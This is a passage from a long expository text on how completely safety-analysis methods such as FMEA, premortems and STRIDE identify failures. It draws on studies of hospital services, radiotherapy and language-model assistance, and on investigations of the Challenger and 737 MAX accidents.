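Potts and colleagues used a variant that corrects for small samples and estimated a total of 190 risks. The two groups together listed about 110 different risks, which would leave about 80 that neither group thought of.

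The calculation depends on four assumptions, none of which fully holds: both groups looked for the same set of risks, every risk was equally easy to find, the groups worked independently, and someone matched the entries correctly.

Some failures are much more obvious than others, which makes the estimate too low. Suppose a system has 40 obvious failure modes, each of which a team has an 80% chance of listing, and 160 obscure ones, each with a 10% chance. Each team would list about 48, and about 27 of those would be on both lists, nearly all of them obvious. The formula would give a total of 85 when the true number is 200. In London, the shared diagram also lowered the estimate. A group had little chance of naming a risk outside the diagram, so the estimate of 190 mostly leaves such risks out.

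Other problems push the estimate up. The SWIFT group listed 16 risks for the first task and 12 for the next two together, while the FMEA group listed 8 and 25. Groups that spend their time on different tasks will find fewer of the same risks, even if either could have found the other's with another hour. Nine of the ten participants wanted more time. Listing events that could never happen also raises the estimate. If ten of the unmatched entries on each list were of this kind, removing them would lower the estimate to (51 × 62) ÷ 23, or about 137.

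The estimated total number of risks also depends on how the two groups' lists are matched. The SWIFT group recorded "Patient is unaware of invite" as one risk, while the FMEA group split it into two according to who had sent the invitation, so the number of full matches depends on which list one starts from. Counting only full matches gives a total of about 265, and counting partial matches as full ones gives about 150. Chance adds about as much uncertainty again, since the confidence intervals that Potts and colleagues report for the overlap correspond to totals between about 140 and 280.

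The exact figure therefore means little. But even without the formula, if the 110 or so different risks are all real, the SWIFT group found at most about 55% of the risks in the service, and the FMEA group at most about 65%.

### Two groups using the same method

To test reliability, Shebl and colleagues had both of their antibiotic groups use FMEA, which removed the choice of method as a source of difference. Westgard's essay for medical laboratories, *Is Risk Analysis Reliable?* (2012), summarises how far the groups agreed.

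| | Group 1 | Group 2 | In common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure modes | About 50 | About 50 | 17 |
| Causes | 21 | 32 | 10 |
| Recommendations | 26 | 39 | 9 |
| Sum of risk priority numbers | 1,165 | 4,518 | |

About a third of each group's failure modes were also on the other group's list, much as in the warfarin service, so lists can differ this much even when the method is the same. The groups also disagreed on the five most important failures, and their average risk priority numbers were about 23 and 90. The hospital trust would have spent its money on different problems depending on which group it followed.

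The formula gives an estimated total of (50 × 50) ÷ 17, or about 147 failure modes. The two groups together listed 83 of these, or 56%. Their lists covered a similar share of logged incidents, 59%, but the match is partly luck, because the first figure counts kinds of failure and the second counts reports. Still, two quite different checks suggest that the groups together found a bit more than half of what they were looking for.

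The estimate does not identify the missing failures. Both groups made the same mistake of leaving out omitted doses.

A second group takes a lot of staff time. Westgard quotes an editorial by the same researchers, who found that published healthcare FMEAs took an average of eight 90-minute meetings of eight people, or 96 hours of staff time. That is probably why hospitals seldom repeat one. With the extra work, the second antibiotic group added 33 failure modes to the first group's 50.

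People may disagree even when they score the same list of failure modes. In *Failure modes and effects analysis for surface‐guided DIBH breast radiotherapy*, physicists and radiation therapists gave significantly different detectability scores to 44% of the failure modes, and the physicists generally thought the errors harder to catch. Inexperience is an unlikely explanation, because everyone had at least three years' experience with the technique. Physicists had designed many of the department's checks, so they may have known better what those checks would miss.

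### Failure lists from 62 radiotherapy studies

Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, tried to compare different teams' analyses across 62 studies, most of which used FMEA. The studies overlapped too little for this, so the reviewers pooled the high-risk failure modes instead. They extracted 579 such failure modes from patients' path through treatment, of which about 317 were unique.

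A few failures came up repeatedly. Errors in the prescribed dose appeared 25 times, in outlining the tumour or organs 21 times, and in identifying the patient 20 times. This looks like the mixture of obvious and obscure failures that makes the capture–recapture estimate too low.

This is weaker evidence of unreliability than the two London comparisons because the departments had different machines and treated different cancers. Some published every failure mode, while others published only part of their high-risk list. The cut-off for "high risk" also varied. Six studies used a risk priority number above 100, and others used cut-offs from 20 to 300 or took the top ten. A failure may be missing from one department's list only because its team scored it 96 and another team scored it 105.

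The review also includes a Chinese department that analysed the same treatment twice. It classed the top fifth of its failure modes as high-risk, which gave 25 the first time and 20 the second, all of them new. The team hadn't necessarily changed its mind, since it had presumably dealt with the first 25 and the rule always selects a fifth of the failure modes.

### Security threats and an expert's list

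Software engineers hold similar sessions to imagine how an attacker might abuse a system. Many use STRIDE, a Microsoft method named after six kinds of threat: spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The team draws how data moves through the system, then checks which threats apply to each part of the drawing, with the help of a catalogue of typical threats.

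Experts can score a team's work by deciding which threats apply to the system, then calculating the team's precision (the share of its entries that are correct) and recall (the share of the experts' threats that it found). Recall resembles coverage, but it is measured against the experts' opinion rather than a record of attacks.

*A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) evaluated threat analyses by 57 master's students over three years. In the first two years, ten teams analysed an online newspaper system, with an average precision of 81% but an average recall of only 36%. Two teams raised the average recall by finding 63% and 96% of the threats, while the other eight found between 13% and 37%. The team that found 96% also reported the most incorrect threats, 15. In the third year, four teams analysed a version with some security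 controls already in place, and precision and recall were slightly lower, at 76% and 31%.

Teams that spent longer didn't find more threats, but teams that rated the search as harder did, perhaps because they had noticed how much there was to find. Most students called the steps easy or of normal difficulty, and Scandariato and colleagues got the impression that the students didn't realise how many threats they had missed.

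The students had the same catalogue that the experts used to decide which threats applied. The low recall therefore shows how incompletely the teams worked through the catalogue, but it can't show whether the catalogue had gaps. Experts' lists are also the work of a small team. For *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022), one experimenter merged the reference lists from an earlier experiment, and the researchers then agreed on a final version among themselves. Recall is therefore another measure of agreement between two teams, one of which is assumed to be right.

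Professionals did somewhat better in a small study by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019). Seven people from the vehicle industry formed two teams and examined software that lets a driver or technician update a vehicle's electronics from a phone. One team used ordinary STRIDE. The other used a variant that first marks the most valuable assets, then follows only the threats to those. The team using ordinary STRIDE found 12 correct threats and the other found 13, with six in common.

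The teams agreed more on the high-priority threats. The team using the ordinary method found four, and the team using the variant found the same four plus four more. But one team had three people and the other had four, so the better result may have come from the people rather than the variant. Tuma and colleagues acknowledge this possibility for other differences between the teams.

The researchers recorded the sessions, so they could see why each team missed threats the other found. Often a team had looked in the right place but dismissed the threat. The ordinary team wrote "Repudiation is not a problem" at a point where the other team had found a threat. The other team missed six of the ordinary team's threats, three because its rules excluded that part of the system and three because it judged the attack infeasible. A second team can therefore help even if it only reconsiders what the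 first one rejected.

Vagueness was a problem again, as the researchers couldn't judge 15 of the ordinary team's 27 threats because the team hadn't explained how an attack would work. One entry read "The phone can be hacked." The other team had discussed eight of those 15 threats and found each attack infeasible, so some of the ordinary team's extra entries probably weren't real threats.

| Comparison | Entries on each list | In common | Different entries in all | Estimated total | Share that at least one team found |
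|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potts and colleagues | 61 and 72 | 23 | 110 | 190 | 58% |
| Shebl and colleagues | 50 and 50 | 17 | 83 | 147 | 56% |
| Tuma and colleagues | 12 and 13 | 6 | 19 | 26 | 73% |

The last row rests on only six shared threats, and one more or fewer would move the estimated total to 22 or 31.

### Lists from language models

A language model costs far less than 96 hours of staff time, so several researchers have tried using one as the second team. Nair, Court and colleagues (2026), in *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, tested four models on software that plans radiotherapy automatically. Experts had already analysed the software twice, listing 68 failure modes in 2019 and 290 in 2022. Physicists, developers and quality engineers who knew the software each chose a model and prompted it in their own way, and some also gave it the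 user manual.

The models produced 190 candidate failure modes. The team rejected 44 (23%) as too vague, implausible or irrelevant, including an error with a type of scan that the software doesn't accept. Another 67 were duplicates, which left 79 that were not on the experts' earlier lists.

Most of the 79 were minor. The team gave them an average risk priority number of 36, and only three scored above 125, the threshold from the 2022 analysis. All three involved staff assuming that somebody else, or the software, had done a check. The highest-scoring one, "QA step bypassed", is close to a 2022 entry about staff not doing the necessary physics checks. Nair and colleagues count it as new because its cause is different, though a stricter judge might have called it a partial match.

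The study doesn't show how many of the experts' failure modes the models would have missed. The team wanted only new ideas and removed anything already on the earlier lists, so there is no overlap figure to put into the formula. The 79 entries suggest that two rounds of expert analysis had left gaps, at least for small risks.

The models scored the failures much higher than the experts did. Their average severity score was 7.3 compared with 4.1, and their average risk priority number was 110 compared with 36. They also ranked the failures differently, which suggests they weren't simply more cautious. For any two failure modes, the models and the experts agreed on which was riskier about 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The experts aren't a perfect standard, though, because some of them had helped to develop the software and may have been inclined to see its faults as mild.

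Two user groups in South Africa reviewed the ten highest-scoring entries. They found several plausible but thought their own safeguards would catch most of them. They were more worried about someone accidentally exporting the wrong plan.

Other evaluations also suggest that models are better at producing ideas than at judging them. *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025) tested ChatGPT on six consumer products, with product safety professionals rating its analyses. ChatGPT did best at brainstorming failure modes and ways to reduce risks, but its output contained errors, and the professionals found its advice too generic and occasionally outlandish. *Large language models powered system safety assessment* (Kaya, Bovell and Sujan, 2025) tested ChatGPT and Gemini on two other kinds of safety analysis, which they carried out without help. Both produced weak analyses,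 although ChatGPT's were generally more comprehensive. All these tests used older models, and newer ones may do better.

Asking several models may add less than asking several people. The evidence comes from a different task, reviewing research papers on microbes and cancer, in *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal*. When asked for a study's limitations, the models tended to give similar answers, while the experts gave different, complementary ones. Each model's answer tended to combine points from several experts. One model might therefore add more than one extra colleague, but a second model would add little.

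The models and the human evaluator differed in the errors they found in the papers' results. GPT-5 found only one of the four errors that the evaluator found, but also three that the evaluator missed.

Capture–recapture would be misleading if models' hazard lists are as similar as their lists of limitations were. Suppose two models each list 50 failure modes for the clinic's alarm and share 40 of them. The formula gives a total of about 63, so the clinic would think the 60 it had found were nearly all of them. But the lists may overlap because the models were trained on much the same text, and both could miss a failure that occurs because deliveries sit on the reception desk.

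## Premortems on real projects and investigations of real failures

Comparing two lists can reveal gaps in both, but it can't show what people do with the entries after the meeting. Some teams have published accounts of premortems on their own projects, usually written by participants. Accident investigators start with a failure and search the files for earlier predictions of it.

### A tablet for first-time users

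In *Identifying and Addressing Risks in the Early Design of a Sociotechnical System* (2022), Bettin, Steelman and colleagues describe two premortems on a system they were designing at Michigan Technological University. Rural libraries would lend tablets to people with little or no computer experience, and an app would connect each borrower by video to a human tutor. The six-person team included software developers and specialists in how people use technology, and the two groups had been worrying about different risks.

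Elizabeth Veinott, a co-author of the paper who had already tested premortems on students, led the sessions but wasn't on the design team. One premortem dealt with a tutoring session and the other with borrowing and returning the tablet. In each, the team members wrote down reasons for failure alone and read them out in turn, as in Klein's version, but anyone who had written the same reason raised a hand. They sorted the reasons into groups, went through the same routine for solutions, and then marked the ideas that nobody on the team had considered before. The whole process took about an hour and a half.

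| Premortem | Failures | Solutions | Some of the failures | Some of the solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring session | 17 | 15 | No tutors log on; the tablet is busy updating; the tutor can't solve the problem | A second tutor for hard problems; a message telling users that an outage isn't their fault |
| Borrowing and returning | 13 | 18 | A borrower crushes the tablet in the returns box; the librarian makes it sound difficult; nobody has heard of it | A case that is hard to fit in the box; help for librarians through a QR code |

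Of the 33 solutions, 15 were new to everyone on the team. Bettin and colleagues don't report how many of the 30 failures were new to everyone.

Some entries exposed assumptions the whole team shared. While discussing a flat battery, the members realised that a borrower might not know how to plug the tablet in, and they proposed lending a spare charger with instructions. When they considered that a librarian might put people off, they noticed that every librarian they had worked with was already keen on the tutoring programme. They had designed nothing for one who was unfamiliar with it or nervous about explaining technology.

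An FMEA would have been hard to do at this stage because the team didn't yet know what all the parts would be. Bettin and colleagues give this as a reason for using a premortem early. But they warn that it can't guarantee a complete list of possible failures, and they recommend that teams designing dangerous systems use it alongside more deliberate methods.

They report no later check of the lists against what happened when people used the tablets. Such a check would be fairly easy, since libraries record loans and tutors write notes on their sessions (although one of the 13 listed failures is that tutors never enter their notes). Vague entries such as "App doesn't work" would be hard to score, though. The show of hands recorded how many people had thought of each failure independently, which a capture–recapture estimate needs, but the published tables leave out the counts.

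### Plans that changed and plans that didn't

Teams can foresee a problem and still leave it in the plan. In *Premortems in Game Development Teams*, Roose, Lehman and Veinott followed ten teams (68 people in total) that held premortems early in a year-long game project. On average, a team found 17.8 reasons for failure, or between two and three per member, and 16.7 ways to deal with them. Many of the reasons concerned poor execution of the design, poor communication, or a game with too many levels or branches. Most teams thought of solutions, but few reduced the game's scope, which surprised the researchers.

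Writing "reduce the number of levels" on a list is easy, but deleting a level means giving up something that a team member wanted to make. The teams may also have been right to keep their designs if they judged that they could manage the complexity. *What Went Right and What Went Wrong* analyses 155 postmortems that developers published on the website Gamasutra over 16 years. These postmortems could help show how often complexity does make games fail, but developers who write one have usually finished a game, so the collection probably leaves out many of the worst failures.

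In Klein's examples, the plan does change. The best known involves an algorithm that was too slow for laptops in the field. In another, a senior executive suggested that a research project had "failed" because the team had no time to prepare a business case before the company's next review of new products. Nobody had mentioned time limits during the 90-minute kickoff meeting, and the project manager quickly revised the plan to fit the review.

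In both cases, someone in the room already knew the important fact. The premortem got that person to say it, which is valuable but isn't the same as predicting a failure nobody knows about. Two other entries were closer to predictions. At a premortem for a billion-dollar environmental project, one executive imagined that interest had faded when the chief executive retired, and another imagined that a government agency's policy changes had weakened the business case. Klein doesn't report whether either happened.

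He also chose the examples himself, and a premortem that produced nothing would make a poor story. The laptop case is still persuasive evidence that one session helped, because the software would have been of little use without the change, but it doesn't show how many others did.

### Premortems with no written record

Miller and Rosenblum (2017), in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem*, recommend premortems for US national security strategies and plans. From 2002 to 2007, Miller led an outside team that reviewed military concepts and strategies for the Pentagon. They write that in a couple of dozen reviews, the team and the officials who requested the review always learned something new from the premortem. This is an easy test to pass, since one minor surprise per session would be enough.

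Their account of the drawbacks is more informative. Opponents inside the government may use the list against a plan by telling the secretary that a group found a dozen major problems in an hour. The results may leak to the press or Congress, and even holding a premortem could weaken support. Participants may also water down the plan or delay the work by trying to remove every risk, although a plan with very little risk may also have little benefit. A professor quoted in the Journal of Accountancy similarly worries that premortems could make companies too cautious to grow.

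Miller and Rosenblum therefore held their premortems quietly, in a trusted group, and kept no written record. That probably made people more willing to speak, but it also means nobody can compare those two dozen sessions with how the plans turned out. Researchers need a dated list of concerns to measure coverage, and the people with the most sensitive doubts have good reason not to write them down.

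### Candour, shared understanding and alertness

Defenders of the premortem often argue that it is valuable mainly because it lets people voice doubts safely, gives a team a shared picture of its work, and makes members quicker to notice trouble later. If they are right, a premortem could be worthwhile even if its list misses many of the real failures.

The evidence that premortems encourage candour is mostly testimony. *Premortems*, by McKinsey consultants, describes team members competing to raise the most worrying issue and winning admiration for it. In its main example, a technology company was about to design an analytics system for an aviation programme. The project leader read out a reason for failure first, to show that honesty was welcome, and after three rounds the biggest problems identified were organisational. The team needed resources and approval from senior managers, and some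 future users didn't want to learn a new system. Suokas and Pyy found that HAZOP and similar methods had the most difficulty identifying these kinds of problem, so the premortem may complement those methods. However, McKinsey sells advice on organisational problems, and its consultants may be more interested in them than in technical faults.

McDermott remembers a premortem that Klein led about twenty years earlier, when she was a new graduate. She recalls that it got everyone talking and brought the group together. She has forgotten the details of the project, so her memory is evidence of the mood in the room but not of the quality of the group's list of possible failures. She also remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to prove she belonged. People in that position may offer an impressive reason for failure instead of the dull one they believe.

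The evidence that these exercises improve shared understanding is somewhat better. In De Bakker's experiment, groups that identified risks did better work, apparently because they talked, and students in the classroom study got better at taking each other's perspective. Bettin's team also reported broader views of the system, but they relied on their own judgment and didn't measure this.

Klein's claim that a premortem makes a team more alert to early signs of trouble has the least support. Neither his article nor the other accounts here include a test of it. Researchers could test it by giving teams a series of progress reports with a warning sign hidden in one of them, and timing how long teams with and without a premortem take to notice it.

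Encouraging candour is most useful when somebody knows about a danger but has kept quiet. In an interview with the consultancy Red Team Thinking (2021), Klein said that almost every time he had studied an event that "nobody predicted", he could find people who had been warning about it. These people had already spoken up, so a session that only helped them repeat their warnings might not have been enough.

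### The joint in Challenger's booster

A design team may never list a possible failure, may list it but describe it wrongly, or may list it correctly and not act on it. NASA and its contractor made all three errors, at different times, with a joint in the space shuttle's booster rockets.

Each of the space shuttle's boosters was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between them. The second ring was there to take over if the first failed. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through one of these joints shortly after launch and destroyed the shuttle Challenger, killing its crew of seven. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traced the joint's history.

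Neither NASA nor the contractor, Morton Thiokol, expected hot gas to touch the O-rings. Thiokol's analysis predicted that the joint would close more tightly under pressure. In 1977 engineers filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor, and the joint instead opened by up to 0.052 inches. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, recommended a redesign that October. In January 1978 he drafted a memo, which his branch chief signed, warning of gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure".

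NASA used FMEA to find the space shuttle's most serious potential failures and put them on a Critical Items List. In November 1980 it put the solid rocket motor's joint in category 1R, meaning that a failure could kill the crew but that the joint had a backup seal. In the accompanying text, NASA contradicted this by acknowledging that the second O-ring was no longer compressed, and might not seal, once the motor reached about 40% of its maximum expected pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme at the time of the Challenger accident, told the Rogers Commission that he would have put the joint in category 1, with no backup.

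**NASA listed the failure but did not act on it.** It removed the R in December 1982. The new entry described the effect of a leak as "Loss of mission, vehicle and crew" through burning and a probable burst of the case, which is close to what happened three years later. Shuttle rules required a backup for parts like this, so NASA had to change the joint or exempt it. L. Michael Weeks signed the exemption in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. He recalled that people thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

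The last two errors overlapped. Several managers told the Commission that, even after the change, they believed the second ring would work unless the parts fit together badly. NASA had not written that condition into the entry. The Rogers Commission also found that most of the problem reports from Thiokol and Marshall still listed the joint as 1R, and that contractors at Marshall were entering it that way more than five weeks after the accident. The people who decided whether to fly were relying on an older version of the list that made the joint look safer.

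Meanwhile, boosters came back with scorched O-rings. Thiokol calculated that gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a laboratory test showed that a ring missing 0.095 inches would still seal. NASA accepted that 0.005-inch margin as a reason to keep flying. In April 1985 an O-ring in a different joint, at the nozzle, lost 0.171 inches, more than twice the highest forecast of 0.070 inches for those joints. Marshall put a formal constraint on the next six launches but didn't tell the rest of NASA, and the shuttle kept flying.

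That July, Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly sent the company's vice president of engineering a memo titled *SRM O-Ring Erosion/Potential Failure Criticality*. He warned that the same damage could occur in a joint between segments, and that whether the joint held would then be a "jump ball."

Even the corrected entry did not mention cold, the condition that made Challenger's last launch especially dangerous. When engineers judged the second ring in 1982 and 1983, they considered the shape of the joint but not how well cold rubber springs back. Challenger's joints were at about 31 °F (−1 °C) at launch, while the coldest joint on any earlier flight had been at 53 °F (12 °C).

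NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) discusses the work of the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who calls what happened the "normalization of deviance". People see an anomaly, nothing terrible follows, and they gradually come to treat it as normal. On this view, each safe landing had persuaded the managers that the danger was less serious than the list suggested.

### The alarms missing from the 737 MAX assessment

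Boeing's error with the 737 MAX was mainly one of description. The aircraft's new engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions, so Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). If either of two sensors indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, a surface on the tail.

A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, one sensor gave a falsely high reading, about 20° above the other sensor on the Lion Air flight and about 59° above it on the Ethiopian Airlines flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), compared the flights with parts of Boeing's safety analysis.

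Boeing's engineers had identified the hazard of MCAS activating when it shouldn't and moving the stabiliser as far as it could. They rated it "major", which is below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Pilots had also tried it in a simulator, but Boeing created the problem by moving the stabiliser directly instead of giving the simulator a false sensor reading. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the controls grow heavier and noticed the nose drop.

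On each of the two flights, the faulty sensor also set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's speed and altitude readings disagreed. Boeing's rating depended on pilots recognising the runaway stabiliser and responding at once. The crews had to do this amid warnings that pointed to other problems, and they didn't respond as Boeing had assumed.

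An analyst who searches for failures by starting with the function asks what happens if MCAS activates by mistake, and finds that the nose goes down. FMEA starts with the part, so the analyst asks what happens if the sensor reads too high, and finds that MCAS and the stick shaker both activate and the instruments disagree. The NTSB reviewed only the sections of the stabiliser analysis about MCAS, so Boeing may have considered the sensor's other effects elsewhere. But neither the simulator tests nor the analysis the NTSB saw combined all the sensor's effects.

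Boeing used the same assumptions about pilots for all its models, and guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed them. A joint study by the FAA and industry had noted in 2002 that nobody had a good method for estimating how often crews would make mistakes with a particular design.

The NTSB report also describes a case in which people acted on a correct description of a failure but did not prevent it. In November 2018, after the first crash, the FAA told 737 MAX crews what a false reading could do and instructed them to switch off the electric trim. Four months later the Ethiopian crew apparently switched it off, but the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling back to stay level. Flight data suggest that the switches were on again shortly before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

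### What a coverage count would make of these cases

| Error | Example | Would the failure count as covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Never listed | Booster joint opening under pressure, before the 1977 test | No |
| Listed but wrongly described | MCAS activating by mistake, without the accompanying alerts | Probably, as a full or partial match |
| Listed but not acted on | Booster joint after December 1982 | Yes |

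If a researcher scored NASA's list against the accident, Challenger would count as a hit and raise the list's coverage, although listing the failure did not save the crew. In the invented example, nobody acted on the two failures the clinic correctly predicted, the open door and the outdated phone number, either.

A case can be hard to assign to one error. NASA's managers knew about the joint but misunderstood its backup, so one investigator might say they misdescribed the danger and another that they didn't act on it. The controller fault at the Danish distillation plant, which was recorded ambiguously, also fits both descriptions.

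### Errors that programmers had already anticipated

Two famous accidents can't show how common each error is, but a random sample of failures can give a better idea. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) randomly sampled 198 failures that users had reported in five widely used systems for storing and processing data across many computers. They studied the reports and the discussions between users and developers. The systems were designed to keep working when individual components fail.

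The events leading up to a failure tended to be complicated, often with several unusual things happening in a particular order, and a team would struggle to think of them in advance. But the last step was usually simpler. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software detected a non-fatal error and then handled it badly.

The clinic's alarm might send its text through an outside service that sometimes replies "not sent". The programmer knows this and writes a branch of the program to handle that reply, but leaves it empty, meaning to finish it later. When the refrigerator warms up while the service is down, the alarm receives the reply and does nothing. The programmer in effect listed this failure by writing the branch, but it still occurred because nobody finished or tested the response.

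For most of these disasters, a team could have found the problem without imagining the whole chain of events, by asking what would happen after each error the program already recognised and testing the answer. Yuan and colleagues concluded that simple tests of the error-handling code would have prevented most of the critical failures. That conclusion depends less on hindsight than it may appear to, because developers can test all of this code without knowing which piece will cause a disaster.

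The sample contains only failures that users reported, so it leaves out error-handling code that worked and failures that designers foresaw and prevented. The 92% therefore doesn't mean that most error-handling code is faulty. Systems that already tolerate ordinary faults will mostly fail because of the faults that their designers handled badly, and a simpler program might fail in other ways.

### Hindsight and the choice of cases

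Accident investigators know which part failed, so they know which files to open. In Challenger's case they found memos, test results and an entry on a list of critical items that described the disaster. They didn't look as closely at the other critical items, some of which may have had alarming memos of their own and never failed. If engineers had written such memos about 50 parts and one part then destroyed a shuttle, someone reading only about that part would think the warning was unmistakable, but a manager at the time would have had 50 warnings to weigh.

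People also tend to see an event as more predictable once they know it happened, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Wiley Bunn, who was in charge of quality at Marshall, told the Commission that if anyone had assembled the O-ring data properly, the trend "just jumps off the page at you". The Commission agreed, and wrote that more than half of the missions from the tenth onwards had damage or leakage at a joint between booster segments. But its own list of flights shows scorching, soot or erosion there on only six of the 15 flights from the tenth up to the one before Challenger. Adding the nozzle joints brings the number to 12, compared with two of the eight earlier flights whose boosters NASA recovered. The trend was steep, but slightly less obvious than the Commission made it sound.

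Documents written before an accident are therefore better evidence than memories collected afterwards. The 1982 list entry and Boisjoly's memo predate the January 1986 accident, so hindsight can't have influenced them. Hindsight could have influenced Weeks's recollection that nobody worried much about the booster, and he also had an interest in explaining why he signed the exemption.

Hindsight makes it hard to turn past accidents into predictions. *Applying organizational psychology as a design science* (Clegg, Robinson and colleagues, 2017) proposes PreMiSTS, a nine-stage method for predicting malfunctions in systems that combine people and technology. The paper illustrates the method with the breakdown of care at a hospital in Mid-Staffordshire, England, between 2005 and 2009, and a 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg that killed one person. Analysts look for conditions behind earlier disasters,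 such as managers who care mainly about financial targets, or track that no maintenance team feels responsible for. With experts' help, they build a model from these conditions, collect data on every hospital or section of track, and rank the hospitals or sections by risk.

Clegg and colleagues did not test any predictions. They write that they have "not yet tested our method with real people in real organizations", and call this a major limitation. Both disasters had already happened, so finding warning signs in them doesn't show that the same signs would predict the next one. They respond to the objection that the signs look obvious by arguing that, if they were, the accidents would not keep happening. Challenger is a counterexample, because people had described the danger in writing for years before the accident.

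Their proposed test is better than their defence of the method because it includes places where nothing has gone wrong. Inspectors would visit, for example, the riskiest 5% of places and an equal number of others, then count hits (flagged places with problems), false alarms (flagged places without problems) and misses (unflagged places with problems).

Suppose a railway has 1,000 sections of track, and inspectors visit the 50 that the model flags and 50 of the others, chosen at random. They find serious faults in 20 of the flagged sections and five of the others. Since one in ten of the randomly chosen sections is faulty, about 95 of the 950 unflagged sections probably are too. The model would then have flagged 20 of about 115 faulty sections, or about 17%. Counting only the inspected sections would give 20 out of 25, or 80%, which overstates the model's coverage. The model would still help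 the inspectors, because a flagged section would be four times as likely as an unflagged one to have a serious fault.

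## Why discussions of hypothetical failures miss real ones

A design team cannot check for a failure it never thought of. Psychologists and engineers have proposed several reasons why teams miss so many failures, but most of these reasons come from experiments on something other than failure lists. They therefore need checking against what teams are known to have left out. In hospitals, teams mostly left out mundane failures such as omitted doses and delays.

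### Gaps that nobody notices

Engineers often draw a failure as a fault tree, with the failure at the top and its possible causes branching out below. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when part of such a tree is missing (*Fault Trees*, 1978). *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the main figures.

The tree divided the reasons a car might not start into six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. Some saw the whole tree, and others saw a version with three branches missing. Anyone who noticed that branches were missing should have counted those failures under "other".

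| Group | People | Missing branches | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the cut tree | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 29 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | 26 | Battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics | 16 | Starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years' experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as the students. But on the same cut tree, the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing failures to "other", while the students moved only 16%. With 16 mechanics, the gap could be partly luck, and even the mechanics failed to account for more than half of the missing failures.

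In a second study, students who saw a fault tree with branches removed also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Jørgensen's developers, by contrast, grew more optimistic as their lists of risks got longer. This may be because the developers had to work to think of each extra risk, while the students read theirs.

Researchers have disagreed about why people overlook causes that are missing from a fault tree. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) tested three explanations: people can't easily think of causes they don't see (availability), they aren't sure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they assume that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). They found that availability was the broad problem, ambiguity made it worse, and credibility played no part.

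*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* instead proposes that people start by giving every listed category an equal share and then adjust too little. The bias shrank as people knew more about the subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. This account would also explain why people in the 1978 experiments gave a branch more weight once the researchers had split it in two. But it can't fully explain the results, because four categories would get 25% each, and an estimate pulled from 47% towards 25% wouldn't fall to 14%.

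A team that works from a diagram or a catalogue is therefore likely to feel that it has covered nearly everything. Most people in the warfarin workshops did, and the students who searched for security threats seem to have felt the same. Participants in the experiments judged a list that somebody else had written, so the results explain why a team stops looking, but only indirectly explain why nobody thought of "the nurse doesn't give the dose".

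### Vivid stories

In July 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts, to estimate the chances of events in 1983. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations. Both events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone, because the suspension happens whenever both do. But the geometric mean of the estimates was 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension alone.

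Tversky and Kahneman published this in 1983 along with similar results from students. The students put the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and that of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood at 3.1%. Adding a cause makes an outcome easier to believe, and Tversky and Kahneman found that the effect is strongest when the cause is plausible but would not have come to mind by itself.

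One objection is that people may have read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion". *Conjunction Fallacy*, an essay on an online forum, answers that each forecaster saw only one of the two statements, so nothing prompted that reading. But the wording of the question does matter. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one, 65% gave the second group the higher figure. That share fell to 25% when they asked how many men out of 100 instead, and to 11% when they also asked how many were over 55. FMEA teams usually score likelihood as a frequency ("once a month"), which may partly protect them from this error.

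A less famous point in the same work bears more directly on design. A plan succeeds through one chain of likely steps, which makes a good story, but it can fail in many separate ways, each unlikely. If a plan has ten independent steps and each has a 95% chance of going right, the whole plan has only about a 60% chance of success (0.95¹⁰). A team that reviews the steps one at a time will find each one reassuring and may miss the overall risk.

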